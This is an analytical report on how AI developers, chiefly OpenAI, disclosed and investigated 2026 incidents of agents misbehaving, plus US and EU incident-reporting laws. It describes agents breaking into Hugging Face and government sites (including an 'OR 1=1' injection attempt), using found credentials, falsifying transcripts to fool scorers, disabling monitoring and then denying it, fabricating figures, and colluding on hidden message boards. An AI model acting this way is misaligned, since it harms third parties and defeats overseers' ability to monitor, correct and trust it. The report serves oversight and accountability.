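OpenAI later gave two reasons for its silence, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. It said that the wiki activity wasn't a security incident and that it resembled behaviour the company had already disclosed. OpenAI's August report partly supports the second reason, since it described agents passing notes through Artifactory in May. But those agents were using OpenAI's own software, while the wiki agents were writing on somebody else's website. The wiki agents had also been given ordinary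 web searches to do, according to Mowshowitz, so a hacking test couldn't explain their behaviour. The first reason is disputed. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, thought that the agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed.

After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

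### Agents on government websites

For the US government sites, outsiders had a record that OpenAI didn't control. Some of the agents had fetched pages through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves a copy of whatever a user requests. Cable, Chiu and colleagues went through these copies in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), a report by the research lab Transluce.

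They found that on June 17 agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department site about civil rights in schools. One request added "OR 1=1" to a query, an old trick for making a poorly secured database return all its data. It failed. The requests matched a question in a public test of web research: which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to reported victims of race-related bullying? The agents had therefore probably been told to look something up and had tried the trick on their own initiative.

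Over 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". This suggests they came from OpenAI, though anyone could have added the tag. OpenAI was still investigating the case when the story was published. Transluce was more careful about an attempted attack on Library and Archives Canada, in which 13 of 899 requests carried attack code. It said the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but that it couldn't confidently attribute them.

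OpenAI did confirm two other cases. One agent used login details it had found online to get public data from the Census Bureau, and others posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on a forum. OpenAI described both as unexpected behaviour, not breaches. Transluce had also found no access to private information, and the agencies found none in their own checks. But an agent using someone else's login is serious even if it only finds public data, and a reader who saw only OpenAI's summary might miss that.

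OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company hadn't disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked because it was dealing with them in order of severity. This is a sensible way to run a large review, but it means that how long outsiders wait to learn of an incident depends on how severe the company judges it to be.

### Developer, contractor and model

Anthropic said a configuration error had given its models access to the internet during cybersecurity tests, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April. The error explains how the models could reach the three organisations, but not why they broke in or why the public heard nothing until July 30, nine days after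 OpenAI's own announcement.

Choosing how to describe an incident's cause is harder when a contractor is involved. Suppose a testing firm leaves a network connection open, the developer's model uses it to attack a third party's server, and the developer had no monitoring of its own. Calling this a misconfiguration makes the testing firm look responsible. Calling it misalignment, the industry's term for a model doing what its makers didn't intend, blames the model, and calling it poor oversight blames the developer. All three descriptions would be accurate. The two companies may find it easiest to agree on misalignment because it doesn't directly blame either of them, although the developer would then have to explain why its model attacked the server.

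A contractor can also add to the delay, since it may have to tell the developer before anyone tells the victim. If its contract forbids it to speak to outsiders, or it hopes for more work, it will probably leave the announcement to the developer. Meta and Google were both in this position with Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks. The UK AI Security Institute, which normally checks other people's models, was in a different position when it reported on its own tests. An evaluator that set up a test is involved in the incident if the test fails, so somebody else should check its account.

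According to Inc. Russia's summary, OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to an unusual combination of test conditions, a persistent model and interaction between agents. That explanation mentions no people, while California's complaint focuses on decisions, such as continuing the tests after the June 27 alert. Readers can compare such explanations by asking what would have prevented the incident and who could have done it. OpenAI could have stopped the tests, isolated them better or watched them more closely. Hugging Face could have fixed the weaknesses in its own systems, but had no control over the agents.

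### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On September 16, eleven days after confirming the wiki case, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In it, the company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report.

Under the framework, any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then assess what happened, whether it affected outsiders and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable, and OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have been in that group. The public could therefore wait longest for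 news of the worst incidents. Such incidents take longer to investigate, and OpenAI may need to warn victims first, but it could set a deadline for a short first notice and publish the full report later.

OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, an unreleased model wrote notes on 27 occasions telling its future self to feel no obligation to be "subservient" and to disregard its normal constraints. In another, a model used its notes to advise concealing mistakes. A third model, looking for earnings figures for a Californian county, used exposed credentials without permission, failed to find the figures and made them up. In the remaining cases, a model uploaded a file so that it could cite the file as a source, and agents passed messages through a software repository or shared files on public websites.

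No outsider could have discovered the notes or the made-up figures from public records, so publishing them is better evidence of openness than confirming a story that Reuters has already run. But OpenAI chose which six incidents to publish, and it said they were not a full list of known cases and did not show how often or how severely its models misbehave. Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still withhold cases.

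Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, had complained earlier that month that OpenAI published categories of risk but withheld specific instances. For example, OpenAI had disclosed that its new model Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight. Outsiders can do little to test such a general warning, but they can check a dated incident on a named website against that site's logs. The six reports partly addressed Stan's complaint.

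Two incidents in October show how the timetable works in practice. On October 3, an employee told an agent not to send any messages about a task, and the agent interpreted this as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that on October 6 another agent removed a monitoring system while moving a program, then told the user that it hadn't. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed both incidents in a blog post on October 20. That was twelve business days after the first incident and ten after the second, so both disclosures met the longer target even when counted from the incidents themselves. OpenAI admitted that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, but the framework had promised that it would publish before it had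 one.

The target doesn't help if nobody notices the incident. On October 16, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" and neither discovered nor disclosed those two until months after they happened.

### Employees who raise cases

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that the framework lets employees ask for a case to be made public but leaves the decision to technical staff. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that senior safety and alignment leaders determine whether a case needs further investigation. Neither article describes a way to appeal to someone outside the company. Letting employees make these requests should make it harder for one manager to keep a case private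 by ignoring it, but helps much less if the senior people agree that it should stay private.

Employees also have to feel safe using the framework. About two weeks after publishing it, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that the company had attributed his dismissal to how he communicated with METR, an outside nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was part of his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI disputed their account.

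Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces an October 9 statement in which OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company also mentioned a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details, saying that employment matters are private.

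Outsiders can't tell from this evidence which side is right. Both have reputations to protect, and OpenAI has the findings of the internal investigation. Whichever side is right, the dismissals could discourage reporting, because employees who don't know what they're allowed to share may say nothing. A published example of what staff may share with an outside investigator would help, even if the three cases stayed confidential.

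### Eighty incidents and 27 disclosures

California sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had admitted to the attorney general's office that it "lost control" of its agents over 80 times during testing. Infobae, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public, or about a third.

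The figure of 80 is unlikely to be too high, because it came from OpenAI and damages the company. But the public learned of it from a party that is suing OpenAI and wants the number to sound alarming. "Lost control" could cover anything from a break-in to an agent posting on a forum, and nobody outside the case can see how OpenAI defined an incident. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations about intrusions, some of which exposed employees' personal data, and that most of these never became public. Victims may prefer not to disclose an intrusion, so keeping some of the intrusions private may not have been OpenAI's choice.

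The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. It says the company answered a demand for documents with a 14-page letter about events it had already disclosed, and that the pause in training and evaluation of OpenAI's most advanced models, announced on September 25, lasted only five days. According to KPBS, OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem all the big AI developers had found.

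### Incidents missing from the table

Although OpenAI has an interest in saying that it was singled out, the claim has some merit. Most rows in the table concern OpenAI, but this doesn't show that its agents misbehave more than other developers' agents. OpenAI runs a great many agents and has been reviewing their past activity, and after July journalists and volunteers were looking for its incidents in particular. A rival whose agents had escaped more often would look safer if it had published fewer cases. California might also have found such a rival harder to sue, since part of the state's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures.

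Outsiders can find agent activity only in places they can search. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds are a handful of posts. Much of the activity lacks independent confirmation, and nobody has traced most of the new sites to a company. Volunteers can search public wikis because the wikis keep a history of every edit. An agent that broke into a private company's network would leave its traces in logs that only the company could read.

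Other incidents leave traces that are technically public but almost impossible to find. Mediafax reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded ChatGPT users' images to hosting services, where anyone with an unlisted link could open them. OpenAI said it had already separated the images from users' accounts and run them through a privacy filter. Volunteers would probably not have found these uploads without OpenAI's help.

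Attribution adds another bias, because researchers recognise OpenAI's agents partly by account names, tags and habits they have seen before. That makes the next OpenAI case easier to identify, while another developer's agents may go unidentified or, if they behave in the same way, be wrongly attributed to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that the later finds extended the known activity to before and after the period covered by the original wiki report, so even the known start and end dates of a case depend on how far people have searched.

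The delays are also biased. The table was compiled in early December, so an October incident could appear in it only if it became public within about two months, whereas a May incident had about seven. Any October incidents that take longer to disclose are missing. The drop in delay from three or four months to two weeks may reflect OpenAI's new framework, but it would look much the same if the company had published the easy cases and was still withholding the others. Comparing May and October incidents after another year would be a fairer test.

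If two parties search for incidents separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many incidents nobody has reported. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose a developer's complete internal list has 80 incidents, and outsiders find 20 without its help, 16 of which are on the developer's list. The developer found 80% of the outsiders' incidents, which suggests that its 80 incidents are about 80% of a total of 100. The estimate is too low if both sides tend to find the same conspicuous cases, as they probably do. The developer also has to show someone its whole list, including the incidents it decided not to publish.

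## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

With a developer's internal records, outsiders could answer many questions that they can't settle from public traces. OpenAI let three outside researchers read part of its records of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers published their findings on August 26, 2026, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and was under contract to METR.

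*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack that grew out of cheating on a test. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, in which an agent must use one particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a shared message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the hidden codes, but they wrongly believed that the test's scoring software would also read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring worked.

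### What each report covers

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July | Mostly July 7–13 |
| What staff noticed and decided | Brief account | Out of scope |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Step by step | In outline |
| Agents' reasoning and teamwork | In summary | At length, with quotations |
| Attacks on OpenAI's own systems | To July 19 | Mostly out of scope |
| Causes in training | Covered | Out of scope |
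| Remedies | Covered | Out of scope |

Only OpenAI describes what happened after July 13. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's research systems. Similar activity inside the company, not the break-in at Hugging Face, triggered the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training, in which it had sometimes unintentionally rewarded models for cheating and for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch.

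OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to early signs such as the message board in May and the June 27 alert. It had another chance on July 5, when responders investigating an outage of Artifactory, the software-package service, found an unauthorised administrator account there. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board.

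Wijk and colleagues can't confirm OpenAI's account of these decisions, because the questions they had agreed to answer were all about the agents, the models and the test. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI, however, had read several drafts of their report and drew on them for its own. So when the two reports agree about the agents, that agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two teams had worked separately. OpenAI says it also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but it doesn't say which findings they validated.

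The outside researchers added the most information about how the agents behaved. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and at least one refused to join for that reason. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to. Some agents also persuaded others to run risky experiments that might help the group but would probably make those who ran them fail their own tasks. OpenAI's report contains none of these findings.

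### Two apparent disagreements

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think most were more interested in the scoring software. They had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted to learn about the scoring software or get access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring software for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

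The motives overlap so much that this is mainly a difference of emphasis, and Wijk and colleagues warn that they didn't inspect the classifications closely. But the emphasis affects how alarming the attack seems. Looking up answers is a familiar kind of cheating, and OpenAI presents it as a long-standing problem for the whole field. Hundreds of agents working together to find out how to deceive an examiner is harder to treat as routine. OpenAI mentions attempts to trick the scorer, but only briefly.

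The second disagreement is about tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI hadn't observed the cases the outsiders found. But the outsiders found the false entries in mid-August and sent OpenAI a revised draft on August 19, so OpenAI had a week to explain the difference.

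The outside investigators didn't check some of OpenAI's most reassuring claims because their scope excluded its safeguards. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when given the instructions and software from one of its public products. It names the product as ChatGPT in one passage and Codex, its programming tool, in another. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI ran two experiments or made a mistake. Wijk and colleagues partly support a related claim. They think the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but they didn't test this.

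### The terms of access

The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They agreed to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they in use or only being tested?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
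- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The company benefits if some of the blame falls on the test, ExploitGym, because others designed it, although OpenAI chose to use it and left agents running on it for days. The evidence does support placing some of the blame there. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

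METR had earlier published a list of questions that such an investigation should ask. The agreement left out three topics on the list: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The first omission mattered nine days after the reports, when the German wiki case came to light. Wijk and colleagues mention in a footnote that OpenAI researchers had told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The limit on questions kept the investigators from looking into whether there were other cases, though there is no evidence that OpenAI set it to hide the wiki.

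OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It said it started with the day a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory and ended with the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates are sensible for a study of that attack, but they leave out how the agents learned to use message boards in May and what they did inside OpenAI in the week before anyone stopped them.

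The investigators couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it ruled out the most direct way to test an explanation. With access, the investigators could have rerun the test with only solvable tasks, or without a message board, to see whether agents still tried to break out.

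The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming. Researchers may be less open next time, now that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers. One of the three says he was dismissed over his contacts with METR.

Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It used this right to protect trade secrets, such as how it had trained the internal model and how often the agents' computing environments reset. It also limited the investigators to thirty quotations of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred. They could paraphrase other passages, but they left out at least one because they weren't sure what it meant. In it, an agent considered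 whether a new method of falsifying its transcript would fool the scorer. Readers could have judged the passage's meaning for themselves if it had been quoted.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason for the limit, because competitors could learn from a model's raw reasoning. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason. To help readers judge, Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. Where they couldn't give a detail, they usually say so. This is more informative than removing details without saying so, though readers still have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

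METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. They spent the credits on analysing OpenAI's own records, so the credits were less of an inducement than the same amount in cash. But the credits could be used only on OpenAI's models, which made it natural to analyse the attack with one of those models.

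### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then roughly 200 more. It had picked them by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. This is a sensible way to find attackers, but it could easily miss agents that helped in other ways, and the investigators couldn't tell how many it had missed.

The outside investigators used the message board to check how complete their transcripts were. On their second visit, they took a random sample of 100 messages, 15 of which related to the attack on Hugging Face. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran a larger check, which suggested that the transcripts, about 285 in all, contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

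On August 3, METR sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data but said it was willing to publish sooner without it, as long as the report clearly described what was missing. OpenAI chose the faster option, saying it would need substantial time to collect everything. After METR's next draft stated that the sample contained only a minority of the activity, OpenAI invited the investigators back to study a fuller set. The invitation is to OpenAI's credit, although it also spared the company a published warning that the outside review had missed most of the attack.

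The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple text search for the message board's location. Including the earlier transcripts, some of which were duplicates, the total was about 1,300. A simple rule like this leaves a company much less room to pick favourable cases, and outsiders can test the result. The investigators drew another 100 random messages, traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them, and linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action. They concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the agents' activity on the board when measured by author, and a little over 90% after allowing for gaps in individual transcripts.

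The investigators discovered only on the third visit, with the larger sample, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. They could also now trace most messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so reconstruct how one agent's idea became another's assignment. If they had stopped after the second visit, their report would have been candid about its gaps but missed one of the most important findings.

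The check has a weakness, because the second record also came from OpenAI. The company copied the message board on July 20, and by then agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it, so they could already have deleted or edited messages. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, since they saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and the agents had little reason to do it. Hugging Face's logs of its own systems provide a better check on the break-in itself. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on July 13, and the transcripts show the agents losing it then.

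### Was it independent?

Critics argue that this investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, selected the first evidence and could remove material before publication. It could also have ended the arrangement at any time, and it decides whether METR gets access after the next incident. OpenAI benefits from being able to say that outsiders examined the attack, and it calls their work independent in its own report.

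The investigators acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but add, "we stand by our substantive claims and conclusions".

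The footnote deserves to be taken seriously because it could hurt METR, whose influence depends on people believing its reports. It doesn't identify which judgment calls changed. OpenAI also commented on more than secrets, and the investigators edited some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. A company that can't change a finding may still benefit if the finding appears late in the report rather than near the start.

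Because of this dependence, readers should trust some parts of the report more than others. Wijk and colleagues thank OpenAI warmly and say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". They may well mean it, but the praise is weak evidence, because investigators who hoped to be invited back would probably write something similar even after a mediocre experience. Their finding that over 90% of the agents on the board joined the attack deserves much more trust, because it was unwelcome to OpenAI and their wish for future access gave them no reason to exaggerate it. Readers still can't correct for anything the investigators left out or softened.

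In the investigators' defence, OpenAI gave them access voluntarily, and without it there might have been no outside account of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI answered their questions, let them return twice and provided more data when they asked. It also let them publish findings missing from its own report, such as how few agents thought of alerting a human. If OpenAI had wanted only a favourable review, it could have ended the project after the first two days.

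These points show that the investigation was useful, which most of its critics would accept, but they don't make it independent. The NTSB decides what a manufacturer may release about a crash investigation, as Boeing found in 2024, but OpenAI, the company under investigation, decided what the investigators could release. They were closer to the pollution auditors in Gujarat who needed the plants' goodwill to get more work, except that METR took no fee and disclosed its dependence.

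### Agents as witnesses to their own conduct

The agents in this attack had a reason to falsify their own transcripts, so the transcripts may not be neutral records. The agents thought they would fail the test if the scorer saw how they had obtained the hidden code. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and around half did under looser definitions.

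Agents had successfully falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of them, so that the record showed an action or a result that didn't match what had happened. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, such as replacing one harmless word with another. They found no agent that had used the method to hide an important action. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed some known cases.

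More skilful tampering would be harder to find, so the investigators couldn't rule it out. They argue that it is unlikely, because these experiments fell far short of a flawless deception, and agents attempting one should have left some half-successful attempts behind. This argument seems reasonable for the days they studied, but it is weaker for the following week, when agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's systems and might have been able to change older records. The investigators had no transcripts from that week.

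The agents' written reasoning was a useful check on the record of their actions. They often wrote openly that they wanted to fool the scorer, and the investigators found no sign that they tried to disguise the reasoning itself. This check works only as long as agents don't expect anyone to use their reasoning against them. The investigators aren't sure why these agents behaved as if the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. They raise the possibility that the agents learned not to worry about this because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for their reasoning during training.

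### A participant as analyst

The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If an average transcript had two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read 1,300. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

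Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved ran on it, and the rest ran on another OpenAI model of similar size. Sol was therefore reviewing its own actions and those of a closely related model. OpenAI had to switch off some of Sol's safety filters for the work because they interfered with analysing material about hacking.

Sol made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims proved unfounded when checked more closely. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and buried the most important findings. The investigators took a while to catch some of these errors and expect that others remain. They think a competent person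 with enough time would have avoided most of them.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with an innocent description. Sol's write-up didn't make it clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it, even though those agents were accomplices.

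The investigators found no evidence that either analysis agent had misled them on purpose, but they couldn't rule out that Sol lied in some of its work. The model had already cooperated with other agents on things it knew were unwanted, and reading about such cooperation might have encouraged more of it. The investigators also doubted that they would have noticed a lie.

Some findings depend on Sol much more than others. The investigators could count messages with simple text searches and trace authors with random samples. They could also test Sol's work where they knew the right answers. For example, the transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the analysis agents estimated the times. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and compared them with the estimates. Half the estimates were within 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test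 worked best where known times were close together, so OpenAI also supplied 20 correct times as a separate check.

There is no such answer key for an agent's motives. The investigators report that agents often tried to evade automated checks but only rarely, and weakly, considered how to deceive people. This is one of the more reassuring findings, and it comes from searches by Sol, the model that had played down the malicious code change. The investigators say it matches the impression they got from OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion in its own report. But OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion too, so its agreement adds little. The finding may still be right, and people could test it by reading a random sample of transcripts in full.

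### Did Sol favour its own side?

A model used as a judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output more highly than equally good work from elsewhere. The investigation can't establish whether self-preference contributed to Sol's leniency. Most of the transcripts came from a different model, so strict self-preference could explain only a small part of the leniency. Sol might favour writing that resembles its own, including that of a closely related model. It might also adopt the viewpoint of whatever it reads, in which case it would be just as lenient towards a rival company's agents or a human attacker's account.

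The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If Sol is biased towards OpenAI's models, investigators should use another developer's model. If it is biased towards any narrator, switching models might not help, and investigators need to give it better instructions or use more human readers. Wijk and colleagues found that changing their instructions improved the results somewhat, which suggests that bias towards OpenAI's models wasn't the whole problem.

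A fairly simple experiment could separate the two. Suppose human experts collect 100 deceptive acts by OpenAI's agents and 100 by a second developer's agents. Sol and a model from a third developer each review all 200. If Sol flags 60 of the OpenAI acts and 80 of the others, it might be favouring OpenAI's agents, or the OpenAI acts might be harder to spot. If the third developer's model flags 75 and 80, the OpenAI acts are probably only slightly harder to spot, and most of Sol's 20-point gap comes from Sol. If Sol flags 60 of each, it is too lenient with everyone.

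In a real investigation, using another developer's model could mean sending confidential records to a competitor. An open-weight model would avoid this because anyone can download it, so it could run on OpenAI's own computers. It might be less capable than Sol and make more mistakes, but its mistakes would probably be different, and the investigators could focus their own reading on the transcripts where the two models disagreed. They would also need to read some where the models agreed, since both might wrongly classify the same behaviour as acceptable.

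## Laws and bills on reporting and investigating AI incidents

OpenAI voluntarily let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face attack. Legislators can take that choice away from companies by requiring them to report incidents and by giving somebody the power to demand their records. Three US states have passed laws that require reporting but provide little power to demand records. The European Union's law goes further on access to records.

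California acted first with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's law was in force during the incidents of 2026, while the other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

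| | Who must report | What counts | How fast | Who checks | Can the checker demand records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | No express power |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Frontier developers | Same definition | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No express power, but it can make rules requiring more information |
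| **Illinois SB 315** | Frontier developers | Same definition | 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases | Emergency management agency and attorney general; outside auditors every year from 2028 | The law sets access rules for the audits |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Companies that provide the systems | A "serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | Yes |
| **EU AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models** | Providers of the most capable models | A "serious incident"; the code also sets a deadline for security breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes |

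### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states define a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
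- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The agents on DseWiki, the German programming site, hurt nobody, so only the fourth definition could apply to them. Part of it fits well, because the agents traded ways to get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing, and they had been assigned ordinary web searches rather than a test of deception. But OpenAI would have had to report them only if their behaviour also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One engineer might say in good faith that agents swapping tips on a nearly abandoned wiki didn't show this, while another might answer that agents learning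 to coordinate out of their developer's sight could lead to a catastrophe. The company makes this judgement first, and if it decides that no report is due, the state may never learn that the case was open to doubt.

Even the attack on Hugging Face does not clearly meet any of SB 53's definitions. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, which is one kind of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk under the law, but there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. Some agents also falsified their transcripts during a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. This would meet the fourth definition if it demonstrated enough added risk, but a company could argue in good faith that it didn't.

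New York legislators had considered a wider definition. An earlier State Senate text counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior" that no user had requested, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the text's threshold for critical harm, 100 deaths or serious injuries, was higher than California's in one respect. But a developer would not have needed to find any deception or decide that the increase in risk was "material", so the wiki agents would have been more likely to qualify.

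Any reporting rule that depends on how dangerous an incident was leaves that judgement to a company with a stake in the answer. Hospital staff reported falls, which take no judgement to recognise, far more reliably than harm from catheters. Legislators could require AI companies to report similarly recognisable events, such as an agent entering another organisation's computers without permission or switching off its own monitoring. Staff would still have to notice these events, but they wouldn't have to estimate how close each one came to a disaster.

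### When the clock starts

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Under the final New York text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), the 72-hour period starts when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger stops a company from gaining time by delaying a formal decision.

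OpenAI detected its agents' activity on July 19. If the Hugging Face attack had counted as a critical safety incident and both laws had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report it by about July 22 in New York and August 3 in California. It told the public on July 21. In the Australian Medicare case, however, OpenAI may have known for up to seven weeks before it told the government, long enough to miss both deadlines. Those deadlines probably wouldn't have applied, because nobody was hurt in that case either and the definition of a critical safety incident would have left it out.

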